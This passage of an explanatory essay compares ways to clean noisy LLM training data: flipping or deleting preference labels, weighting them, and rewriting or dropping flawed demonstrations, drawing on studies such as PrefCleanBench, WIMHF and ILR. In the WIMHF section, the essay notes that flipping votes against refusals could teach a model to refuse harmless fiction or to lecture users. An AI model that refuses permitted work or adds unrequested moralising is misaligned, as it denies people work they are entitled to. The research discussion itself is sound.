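| AG News, most noise | 33% | about 50% | 54.5% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
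| AG News, least noise | 43% | about 74% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 84.3% |

Keeping only matches gave the highest accuracy every time, though in the noisiest CIFAR-100 test it meant discarding 89% of the data. It also did best on a version of CIFAR-100 with real human labelling errors, but by a smaller margin. Its accuracy there was 57.7%, compared with 56.9% for replacing all labels and 55.5% for no retraining.

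Agreement between two sources is strong evidence when their errors are independent. If that holds for AG News, the accuracies of the labels and the model's predictions imply that 62%, 77% and 90% of the labels that match the predictions should be correct at the three noise levels. Das and colleagues measured 61.8%, 76.5% and 89.6%.

The break-even rule is consistent with most rows, where the replacements were either not accurate enough or only slightly more accurate than needed. The last row is harder to explain, because replacing the labels lost even though about 74% of the replacements were right. The rule requires only about 65% for two-way labels, and the threshold should be lower still with four categories, because random errors are spread over three wrong categories instead of concentrated in one. The likely reason is that a model's errors aren't randomly distributed across examples.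 Das and colleagues show that the averaging classifier errs most on examples near the boundary between classes, and training on those predictions reinforces the model's mistakes. The errors in the AG News predictions were independent of the label noise, but they may have depended on the content of the articles.

### Weighting labels instead of choosing

Flipping gives a corrected label the same weight as any other, and discarding gives it no weight. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derive the best weight for two-way labels. Let $q$ be the probability that the true label is +1, given both the recorded label and the model's prediction. The best target for the next round of training is

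$$g = 2q - 1$$

The sign of $g$ gives the label and its size gives the weight, so an example with $q = 0.5$ has zero weight. Uncertain examples get little weight because a large target on one adds more randomness than information. As in the signal formula, the model's accuracy depends on how closely the targets follow the truth relative to their size.

Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, and a label marks answer A as better. The label alone gives odds of three to one that A is better. If the model independently gives odds of three to one for B, the two cancel and the example gets no weight. If the model gives odds of nine to one for B, the combined odds are three to one for B, and the best treatment is to flip the label and give it half of full weight.

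For the two detectors above, this means flipping the flagged labels but giving them less weight than the kept ones, 53% as much with the better detector and 20% as much with the worse one. The signals rise to about 5,960 and 3,970, higher than with either discarding or flipping at full weight. The weighting also explains why the break-even point is near one half, since a developer who can choose only full weight or none should pick whichever is closer to the right weight.

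The odds calculation only works if the prediction is evidence separate from the label. A model trained on a label may partly repeat it, so the label would count twice. Javanmard and colleagues' algorithm subtracts each label's estimated influence on the model's prediction for that example, but ordinary training does not.

Their analysis also compares replacing every label with the model's prediction and keeping only the labels that match it. Replacing labels works better once the model is accurate enough, and the accuracy required is higher when fewer labels are wrong. In their formulas, which describe very large datasets, the threshold is about 96% if 10% of labels are wrong, 88% if 25% are wrong, and 62% if 45% are wrong.

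Those figures are hard to reach when predicting human preferences. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted users' clear choices 72.8% of the time. If the users' inconsistency came from random slips, about 15% of their choices were slips and the model's real accuracy was about 83%. At that noise rate, flipping the labels a model disputes is better than discarding them only if the model's accuracy is above about 94%, so discarding them would be better here.

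Javanmard and colleagues tested a practical version of their weighting on photographs of pho and ramen, retraining ten times. The crossover column comes from their formulas.

| Labels wrong | Accuracy before retraining | Crossover | Replace all labels | Keep only matches | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79.5% | 84% | 83.1% | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| 35% | 73.2% | 78% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
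| 40% | 67.5% | 71% | 74.6% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| 45% | 58.1% | 62% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 76.6% |

In each row, the first model fell short of the crossover and keeping only matches beat replacing all labels, as the theory predicts for at least the first round. Weighting was clearly best only under heavy noise. At 30% and 35% noise, which are closer to most estimates for preference data, the cruder method of keeping only matches did slightly better, but the differences are within the variation between the three runs. The dataset also has only 1,500 training images. The practical method requires knowing the noise rate and assumes that the model's scores form two bell curves, which real scores may not do.

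Javanmard and colleagues prove that further rounds of retraining with the weighted method don't make a model worse if it starts out poor enough, but can reduce the accuracy of a model that starts out good.

### Why older studies favoured repair

Older studies of noisy data were more favourable to correction. *A Comparison of Noise Handling Techniques* (Teng, 2001) compared three treatments on 12 standard datasets: leaving the noise in and using a learner built to tolerate it, filtering out suspect records, and "polishing" them. Polishing predicts each value in a record from the others and proposes a replacement where the prediction differs from the recorded value. It accepts a set of changes only if ten classifiers then all predict the record's class correctly.

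Polishing often gave better accuracy than filtering or leaving the noise in. On a dataset of zoo animals with the noise level set to 40%, accuracy was 78.3% with the noise left in, 80.3% with filtering and 87.1% with polishing. *Dealing with noise problem in machine learning data sets*, a review of 79 studies published between 1993 and 2018, also found that polishing was generally more accurate than the other two treatments.

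But Teng had corrupted the features as well as the labels. A record with dozens of values is likely to contain at least one error even when each value is usually right. In a dataset of DNA sequences, 98.9% of records contained an error at the 10% noise level. A perfect filter would have discarded almost all of them, while repairing one value could save the rest of a record. A preference label is a single value, so correcting a wrong one saves only the two answers it compares. A long demonstration with one false sentence is much more like Teng's records, so the case for repairing it is stronger.

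Teng also warns that polishing can introduce undesirable features into the data, a risk that accuracy on artificially corrupted datasets may not reveal.

### When errors follow the content

Everything in the break-even rule depends on one assumption, which is that the reviser's errors have nothing to do with what the answers contain. If errors are random, the average that the simple classifier learns from is

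$$\mathbb{E}[\hat y x] = (1-2p)\,\mathbb{E}[yx]$$

Noise shortens this average but doesn't turn it, so more data will eventually reveal the right direction. If the error rate depends on the content, $p$ becomes $p(x)$ and has to stay inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat y x] = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-2p(x))\,yx\big]$$

This generally points in a different direction. More data then makes the classifier more certain of the wrong answer.

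Suppose we use the better detector again, and the longer answer is really better in exactly half of the 10,000 pairs. The original 2,500 errors are random, and so are the 2,000 the detector catches. But its 750 false alarms are all correct labels that favour the shorter answer, and flipping them makes them favour the longer one. The numbers of right and wrong labels are the same as before, so the signal formula still gives 5,625, and flipping still appears better than discarding.

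| Treatment | Pairs left | Longer answer marked better | Signal by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all labels | 10,000 | 50.0% | 2,500 |
| Flip all flagged labels | 10,000 | 57.5% | 5,625 |
| Discard all flagged pairs | 7,250 | 55.2% | 5,390 |
| Flip towards shorter answers, discard other flagged pairs | 8,250 | 48.5% | 6,370 |

Flipping makes the data favour length, although neither the true preferences nor the original labels did. Discarding does less damage, but it doesn't fully avoid the problem because the detector removes too many pairs that short answers won. Among the pairs in which the shorter answer is better, 20% have the wrong label after flipping, compared with fewer than 8% after discarding.

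A sufficiently flexible learner with unlimited data could still work out which answer is better from labels that are 20% wrong, because most of them are right. It could not do so for kinds of pairs that the reviser mislabels more often than not. A reviser could pass the three-in-four test, with 90% of its flips right, and still reverse the labels on every pair of one kind, such as those where the better answer is a refusal.

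The last row of the table suggests a remedy: applying the test separately to different kinds of flips. Overall, 73% of the detector's flags are right, but all of its flips towards the shorter answer are right, compared with only 57% of those towards the longer answer. Flipping the first group and discarding the second nearly removes the length bias and also raises the signal. To do this, the developer must already suspect that length is a problem and needs an audit by someone who doesn't share the detector's bias towards long answers.

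An ordinary test set may not provide that. Brodley and Friedl warn that if the same process labels all the data, the test set contains the same systematic errors as the training data, so a high score may only mean that the model has learned them. If the developer also uses the reviser as the judge, the new preference for long answers will look like an improvement.

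## Do corrected preference labels train better models than deleted ones?

By the break-even rule, flipping labels beats deleting them once about three in four flips are right. Developers rarely know that share, but they can clean the same data both ways and compare the models trained on each version. Yeh and Li did this with five detectors, and deleting usually produced the better model. Other experiments report large gains from flipping, but most did not test deletion.

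### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 cleaning methods. Ten of them come from pairing each of five detectors with both deletion and flipping:

- *Single judge.* GPT-4o scores both answers from 1 to 10 and flags the label if the rejected answer scores higher.
- *Reward gap.* Eight models trained on the dataset itself score the answers. The detector flags the pairs in which the chosen answer has the smallest average lead, or trails the most.
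- *Unanimous vote.* Six public reward models compare the answers, and the detector flags the label if all six prefer the rejected one.
- *Majority vote.* The same six models vote, but four are enough.
- *Prompt gap.* Llama3-8B measures how much the prompt helps it predict each answer. The detector flags pairs in which the prompt helps most with the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, on the theory that such examples are too easy to teach much.

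The other three methods only delete data. Two keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or for variety. The third drops pairs whose chosen answer is too easy to predict from the prompt, or no easier to predict with the prompt than without it.

Yeh and Li applied these methods to HH (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO. Their first measure is the average score that the trained model's answers get from a reward model not used in the cleaning. The second is the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the new model's answer at least as highly as one from a model trained on the uncleaned data.

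The table gives the average reward, with deletion before the slash and flipping after it.

| Detector | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncleaned) | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Single judge | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
| Reward gap | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
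| Majority vote | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
| Prompt gap | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |

Deletion beat flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li also scored the answers with two other reward models, and deletion won 15 of 20 with each. By win-tie rate, deletion won 14, lost five and tied one.

Flipping the labels these detectors flagged also did badly against leaving the data alone, beating it in only 3 of 20 cases, compared with 13 of 20 for deletion.

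Deleting pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF it raised the reward from 6.318 to 8.478, while flipping the same pairs lowered it to 3.179. Yeh and Li then repeated the majority deletion with eight training algorithms, and it beat training on the uncleaned data in 30 of 32 cases. With five base models it did so in 15 of 20, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They ran these extra tests only on their two best methods, both of which delete pairs, so the evidence against flipping comes from one base model and one algorithm.

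### Does the break-even rule fit?

The rule can rank all three treatments, and the order depends on how many of the flags are right.

| Share of flags that are right | Expected order, best first |
|---|---|
| Above about three quarters | Flip, delete, leave alone |
| Half to three quarters | Delete, flip, leave alone |
| A quarter to half | Delete, leave alone, flip |
| Below about a quarter | Leave alone, delete, flip |

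If the rule holds, flipping the flagged labels beats deleting them only when most of them are wrong. Deleting them must then help too, so flipping can never beat deletion on data where deletion does worse than no cleaning.

Of the 20 results, 17 follow one of the four expected orders, but this is a weak test because a random order would fit two thirds of the time. The majority vote's results fit on all four datasets. They imply that between half and three quarters of its flags were right on HH, and between a quarter and half on the other three.

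Flipping beat deletion in four cases, but the rule can explain only one of them, the unanimous vote on HH (6.842 against 6.278). Yeh and colleagues' recheck of HH suggests why. Plain mislabelling explained 64% of the cases where both a similar committee and most people disagreed with the label. If neither answer was better in the rest, flipping would leave a margin of 0.64, enough for it to win. With a majority vote, which also flags less certain cases, deletion came out ahead. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the committees had different members and the 64% leaves out cases where people sided with the label.

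In the other three cases, flipping beat deletion but deletion did worse than no cleaning, contrary to the rule. The most likely reason is chance. When Yeh and Li used the reward gap to delete 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HH, the average reward was 6.143, 5.931, 6.333 and 6.057, with no clear trend. Flipping led deletion by less than 0.23 in all three cases. One of these leads, for the prompt gap on UltraFeedback, disappears under both of the other reward models. It also disappears when 10% of the pairs are deleted, which gives 4.165, instead of the 40% used for the figure in the table.

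The unanimous vote on PKU-SafeRLHF is harder to explain. It deletes only some of the pairs that the majority vote deletes, since any pair that all six models oppose is also one that a majority opposes. Yet the smaller deletion halved the reward, while the larger one raised it by a third. For the voting rule to cause this, labels that all six models opposed would have to be right more often than labels that only four or five opposed, which is hard to believe. Three of the four models trained on vote-cleaned PKU data scored between 3.18 and 3.27, so they may have failed for a shared reason that has little to do with how many labels were right. The results table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs, which might have settled this.

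The amount of data also seems to matter less than the signal formula implies. On HH, the two methods that kept about 6,000 prompts scored 6.720 and 6.770, well above the 6.001 from training on all 160,800 pairs. Under the formula, even 6,000 perfect labels could match the full set only if about 40% of the full set's labels were wrong. Flipping's main advantage over deletion is that it keeps more pairs, which matters little if a few thousand well-chosen pairs are enough.

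### Why the benchmark may favour deletion

Deletion removes the whole example, including any fault in the prompt. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Models tend to answer these with generic or invented text, and flipping the label on two such answers doesn't help. Some flagged pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong. The benchmark therefore compares deletion, which removes bad examples of every kind, with flipping, which repairs only those with reversed labels.

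Flipping a label also affects training twice in Yeh and Li's setup, because they fine-tune on the chosen answers before running DPO. Each flip therefore replaces one demonstration with another. If the flip is wrong, the model first learns to imitate the worse answer and then learns to prefer it. If both answers are harmful, flipping swaps one harmful demonstration for another, while deletion removes both. A developer who trains only a reward model avoids the effect on fine-tuning.

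Yeh and Li think the committee did better than GPT-4o partly because of pairs with two harmful answers. They reason that a single judge has to pick one answer, so it keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee splits and is more likely to delete them. But if the models were guessing, at least four of six would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would delete fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The explanation holds only if the committee's members share some preference between harmful answers.

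No one knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they therefore can't measure how many errors each detector misses or how many good labels it flags. For the same reason, no one can check the shares inferred from the break-even rule.

The win-tie rates are also imprecise. With 200 prompts, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about seven points. Ties count as successes, so a model no better than the baseline can score well above 50%. After the majority flip on PKU-SafeRLHF, the model's average reward was half the baseline's, but its win-tie rate was 55%.

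Models also did nearly all the judging. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 HH prompts and found high agreement, but only for the majority deletion. A reward model with similar preferences to the committee's could still favour data the committee cleaned. Such a bias wouldn't easily explain the gap between deletion and flipping, though, because the same committee chose the pairs for both.

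### Flipping votes against refusals

A developer can also look for a particular kind of bad label and flip only that kind. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents WIMHF, a three-step method for finding readable features that predict people's votes.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and WIMHF subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to summarise such lists with a few active features, then describes each difference. It has 32 features to choose from and uses about four per pair.
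2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, for example "refuses user's request". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. WIMHF keeps the feature only if these judgements correlate with its numerical values.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing for the difference in length.

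Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, including votes from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the Arena votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. In HH, by contrast, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win.

They then flipped the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B on the resulting data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original votes had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. Its accuracy on other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

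The flipped pairs were about 0.4% of the two Arena releases before filtering. Flipping them also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on Arena's Elo scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112 points.

The main text reports no version in which the researchers deleted the 1,000 pairs, so the experiment can't show that flipping was better. There is some reason to expect it was, because flipping adds votes for refusals to counter the votes against them. Deleting 1,000 pairs would leave most of the votes against refusals unopposed, since the refusal feature appears in 16% of Arena pairs. But a developer could also delete many more pairs, and nobody knows how that would compare with flipping.

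The users probably meant what they clicked, so flipping their votes is a policy choice, and whether it's the right one depends on the pair. In one of the strongest examples, a user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who is implied to have eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote it as dark comedy and the other refused. Some developers would want the comedy, and flipping many such votes could teach a model to refuse harmless fiction even if its maths scores didn't change.

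Reading the examples matters because a feature can predict votes without being the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The losing answers brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. For example, one user wanted ideas for elegant formal outfits, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping. Those votes were sensible, and 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A developer who saw only the 34-point drop might conclude that the raters were hostile to environmentalism and flip their votes, which would train the model to lecture.

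WIMHF is also limited to what its short list of features can express. Those features captured 93% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes on Arena, but only 30% on HH. A developer who relied on WIMHF for HH could therefore miss most of what drives the labels.

### Flipping errors that researchers planted

Flipping works best when each bad label is a random swap. In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) randomly swapped 10% to 40% of the labels in two datasets. Their method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. A label is suspect if the chosen answer has much higher perplexity than the rejected one under a well-trained model.

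An ordinary model's perplexities didn't separate correct labels from swapped ones, so Kong and colleagues trained a helper model on about 50 pairs known to be correct. The differences in perplexity within each pair then formed two overlapping bell curves, one for correct labels and one for swapped labels. They retrained the helper several times on the pairs at the two extremes, flipping the labels that looked most clearly wrong, and the curves moved apart. Finally, they flipped every label on the wrong side of the point where the curves crossed.

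With 40% of the labels swapped in Golden HH, a version of HH, ordinary DPO reached 53.15% accuracy, and PerpCorrect raised it to 94.92%. At 10% noise the gain was much smaller, from 92.53% to 97.51%. In a separate test at 40% noise, PerpCorrect's accuracy rose from 81.4% with ten clean labels to 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200.

These gains are weak evidence about real feedback, because flipping the label fixes every planted error, and none comes from a bad prompt or from two bad answers. The pairs in Golden HH must also be unusually easy, since models reach accuracies above 95% on them. On OASST1, a harder dataset of conversations, PerpCorrect reached only 68.5% at 40% noise, up from 52.4%. The main text again has no comparison with deletion. It does include a method that keeps every label and adjusts the training for the noise rate. That method reached 90.45% on Golden HH at 40% noise,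 so most of the gain didn't require finding the bad labels.

Newer methods decide how far to trust each label during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's current scores to decide how much to keep, reverse or neutralise each pair. Its reported mean win rate against ordinary DPO is 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) matches PLC-DPO on randomly flipped labels while changing less, because it mostly corrects pairs that were actually flipped.

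### Replacing every label with a probe's

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, went further and replaced all the labels. They used 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier whose input is a language model's internal activity. They used the probe to label 50,000 pairs and trained models on those labels. In some tests on HH, these models beat models trained on the 50,000 original labels.

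This is surprising, because the probe agreed with HH's own labels only 57% to 62% of the time. That accuracy seems typical of probes, since *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports 61.5% on 8,000 other HH pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif point out that people labelling HH agree with each other only about 63% of the time, so the probe may be close to the highest accuracy possible.

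But the wins depend on the training method. Leaving ties aside, the probe's labels won for three of five models under IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' scores. They lost for all five under DPO and each of two other methods. Even the IPO wins may not reflect better labels. In two of the five IPO tests on HH, models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels, and some of the IPO models produced garbled text.

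The results are also harder to interpret because human raters and the model judge disagreed about a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained with IPO. The version trained on probe labels beat the version trained on original labels 76% to 19% with human raters, but lost to it 45% to 34% with the model judge. The human study had 250 pairs for six comparisons, or about 40 each.

The results under DPO are easier to interpret and fit the signal formula well. Labels that match the originals 60% of the time have a margin of 0.2 relative to them, so 50,000 such labels should be worth $50{,}000 \times 0.2^2 = 2{,}000$ original ones. Galatolo and Beloucif found that 50,000 probe labels were worth between 1,000 and 2,500. A probe can therefore help when people can label only 500 pairs, and training on its labels beat training directly on the 500 pairs for four of five models. But replacing 50,000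 existing human labels with probe labels loses most of their value.

The same tests again suggest that extra pairs soon stop helping. Increasing the original labels from 5,000 to 50,000 raised their win rate against the probe's labels by at most about eight points, and lowered it slightly for one model.

Deleting the pairs on which the probe was least confident barely improved its accuracy, so its confidence is a poor guide to which labels to trust. Asking language models directly was worse, with five models of up to 14 billion parameters matching HH's labels between 47% and 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Bad labels alone can't explain this, because a perfect judge would still match three quarters of the labels if a quarter were wrong. On Nectar, a dataset that GPT-4 ranked, the largest of the five models matched 90% of the labels.

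### What makes flipping work

The strongest evidence for flipping comes from an experiment that compared it with deletion. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs and discarded 14 million. A reward model trained on the remaining 26 million averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. When they flipped the labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs back, the average rose to 88.6, with gains on all seven. In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding flipped pairs helped at every stage.

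If the kept labels were nearly all correct, the break-even rule would require about 72% of these flips to be right. Liu and colleagues probably met that threshold because their detector was built on careful human judgement. People checked an initial set of labels using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled further pairs using similar human-checked examples as a guide. One reward model was trained only on the human-checked labels, and in the large-scale stage a pair was kept only if its label matched the judgement of that model and at least one other source. When Liu and colleagues had language models filter the data without human examples, the score rose by only 0.1.

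Two things limit the comparison with PrefCleanBench. Liu and colleagues put all the human-labelled pairs into the first, smaller stage, so most of their flips probably reversed labels from other models rather than from people. They also trained a reward model, which doesn't learn to imitate the chosen answers, so their flips didn't cause the extra harm that bad demonstrations do.

Flipping labels therefore requires evidence that the flips are right for the kind of pair in question, but it doesn't require a person to read every pair. Movva and colleagues had a narrow target and could read examples of it. Kong and colleagues knew that every error was a swap, and had 50 correct labels to learn from. In PrefCleanBench, a mismatch between a general detector and a label could come from a labeling slip, a defect that flipping can't repair, or a mistake by the detector.

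A developer can get this evidence cheaply by auditing a sample of the flagged pairs, and can then treat each group differently. On HH, flipping worked better for labels flagged by unanimous vote, and deletion worked better for those flagged by majority vote. Both this result and the break-even rule favour flipping the labels that all six models vote against and deleting those that only four or five vote against. Yeh and Li didn't include this combination among the 13 methods they tested.

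## Is a flawed demonstration better rewritten or dropped?

A wrong preference label can be corrected by switching it to the only alternative, but a bad demonstration has many possible replacements. If a writer has just two acceptable choices at each of 20 points in an answer, there are more than a million acceptable answers ($2^{20}$). A model that rewrites the demonstration has to pick one, so it adds content that no person supplied.

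A demonstration's content matters because SFT raises the probability of every word in it, so the model learns its facts, tone and length. The break-even rule for labels doesn't apply to demonstrations because it assumes that a wrong correction does as much harm as a wrong label, whereas a rewrite can be better or worse than the original by any amount.

But a flawed demonstration, like Teng's records, may be mostly sound. If one of a contractor's five career ideas is bad, the developer can cut it without adding anything new. Rewriting is for answers that cutting can't fix, such as those that misread the question or leave out an essential step.

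### Replacing an answer only when a comparison favours it

People who can't write a good answer may still recognise one. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use this to repair demonstrations. Each round of iterative label refinement (ILR) has six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each half.
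3. Have each copy answer the prompts from the half it didn't train on. On its own training prompts, a model tends to repeat the mistakes it has memorised.
4. Ask a person, or a model standing in for one, to compare each new answer with the original demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstration if the new answer wins, but change at most 15% of the set, starting with the most confident comparisons.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the updated set.

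The new answers can be better than the demonstrations because the model learned a great deal in its first stage of training, and training on even flawed demonstrations helps it use some of that. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on a smaller model's flawed answers, the larger one became consistently more accurate than the smaller one. It still did much worse than the same model fine-tuned on correct answers.

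Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations improve as long as the comparisons favour the better answer more than half the time. This is true only if the new answers are at least as good as the originals on average. If a good original is paired with a bad new answer three times as often as a bad original is paired with a good new one, the comparisons have to be right more than 75% of the time.

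### What the replacements gained

In most of the experiments, small models simulated unreliable people. A model with 2 billion parameters, for example, learned from correct answers to half of the training questions and then answered the other half, with some mistakes. Those answers served as the flawed demonstrations. Another copy of the model, trained to pick correct answers over worse ones, supplied the comparisons. The tasks were maths word problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests to refuse (SaferPaca).

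ILR beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model that Ye and colleagues tried. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when the 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of new answers | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on new answers paired with demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
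| DPO adjusted for random label errors | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The method in the second row uses the same kind of comparison as ILR but trains on it with DPO instead of using it to replace demonstrations. It still did worse than ILR, so ILR's advantage comes from more than comparing new answers with old ones.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty lets the model learn the comparisons' mistakes. A strong penalty prevents this but also keeps the model close to an SFT model that has already learned the demonstrations' mistakes. ILR avoids both problems by restarting from the base model each round. When the comparisons were perfect, DPO did improve the model.

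ILR's gains depend on comparing the answers before replacing a demonstration. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of demonstrations each round without this comparison, performance fell in all four settings. A developer who lets a model rewrite every flagged demonstration without checking the results should therefore not expect the same gains.

In a further experiment, crowdworkers under time pressure wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each, and compared answers in 30 to 60 seconds. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", described an unmapped forest in nature. The model's version correctly described a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Another worker preferred it, so it replaced the original in the training set. Over two rounds, which replaced at most 200 of the 1,000 answers, ILR again improved a 70-billion-parameter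 model more than DPO did.

GPT-4o judged the answers in this last test, and it may favour answers that read like a model's. The workers' answers were also generally shorter than GPT-4's, so part of the gain could come from length or style. The maths results don't have this problem, because a program checked the final numbers.

### Would dropping those answers have worked as well?

Ye and colleagues never compare ILR with discarding flawed demonstrations. They do fine-tune one model on only the correct GSM8K demonstrations, but they use that model as a starting point for DPO, and they needed the known answers to find the correct demonstrations.

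A simple calculation shows what such a comparison might find. Suppose 600 of 1,000 maths demonstrations are right, and the model's new answers are right 70% of the time, whether or not the original was. As in ILR's maths tests, the judge compares the two answers only when they differ. It picks the right answer 70% of the time if there is one, and chooses at random if both are wrong. The developer can either replace each demonstration that loses with the model's answer or drop it.

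| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Replace the losers | 742 | 258 | 74% |
| Drop the losers | 546 | 144 | 79% |

Rewriting flawed demonstrations leaves more correct answers in the dataset than dropping them does, but the dataset is less clean. Which method trains the better model depends on how much the extra examples help. In Yeh and Li's preference data, training on a few thousand well-chosen prompts worked better than training on the full set.

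Open-ended questions change the result, because two different answers can both be good. If the judge also compares pairs of good answers and picks at random, dropping the losers removes another 210 good demonstrations, leaving only 480, of which 70% are good. Replacement loses nothing in these cases, since one good answer replaces another. A developer who wants to discard open-ended answers should therefore check whether each one is acceptable, not whether another is better.

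### Rebuilding 123,786 low-scoring examples

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared rewriting with selection in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*. They started with 300,932 examples from five public collections of instructions and answers. GPT-4o-mini scored each example, and a correction step adjusted scores that were out of line with those of similar examples. After removing material that depends on its exact layout, such as code and tables, they had 123,786 low-scoring examples.

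A correct, short answer to a common question can get a low score, because the scoring prompt uses rarity, complexity and informativeness as criteria.

The method then combines examples instead of correcting them one at a time. It groups similar examples, chooses representatives, and gives GPT-4o-mini two or more to merge into one new question and answer. GPT-4o-mini first classifies how closely the sources are related, which determines its merging strategies. After merging, it checks whether the new example covers the sources' main ideas, asks a clear question, gives enough context and answers directly. If a check fails, a fixed rule selects a repair instruction and GPT-4o-mini tries again, up to twice. A second cycle revises only the answer. This produced 54,888 new examples at an average cost of half a cent each.

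Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and averaged their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and other abilities. Every row below uses 54,888 examples taken or made from the low-scoring set.

| Training data | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, unchanged | 48.3 | 54.7 | 66.9 |
| Best selection method | 49.7 | 57.0 | 67.2 |
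| Each example rewritten on its own | 46.1 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Examples merged in one step | 45.6 | 51.9 | 62.4 |
| Rule-guided reconstruction | 52.2 | 57.4 | 69.3 |

Reconstruction came first on all three models, though on Llama it beat the best selection method by only 0.4 points. The best selection method was different for each model, so a developer could not have known in advance which one to use.

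The third row is the closest to what most people would mean by rewriting a flawed demonstration, and on every model it did worse than leaving a random sample unchanged. The reviser was GPT-4o-mini, the same model used for reconstruction, which did work. This is a reason not to simply ask a model to improve each answer, although each of these rewriting results comes from a single training run.

These comparisons all use only the low-scoring examples. A developer would normally have the 131,247 high-scoring examples too, and would want to know what to do with the low-scoring ones. Yang and colleagues cover this case in their supplementary tests. Qwen's scores are lower in those results because the average includes an additional test.

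| Treatment of the low-scoring examples | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50.3 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Keep everything unchanged | 50.6 | 57.7 | 63.3 |
| Drop them and add the reconstructions | 51.2 | 57.7 | 63.1 |

Reconstruction scored about one to two points higher than dropping, but barely differed from keeping everything. The "keep everything" row also includes the layout-dependent material. Differences this small could easily be chance, because when Yang and colleagues trained Mistral on the full set with two random seeds, its scores on MMLU, one of the tests, differed by about 15 points.

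### Repair or distillation?

A reviser that is stronger than the model in training can improve the data by repairing a human answer, keeping what was good in it, or by adding knowledge of its own. Adding knowledge is a form of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Both may raise a benchmark score, but only repair makes use of what the person wrote.

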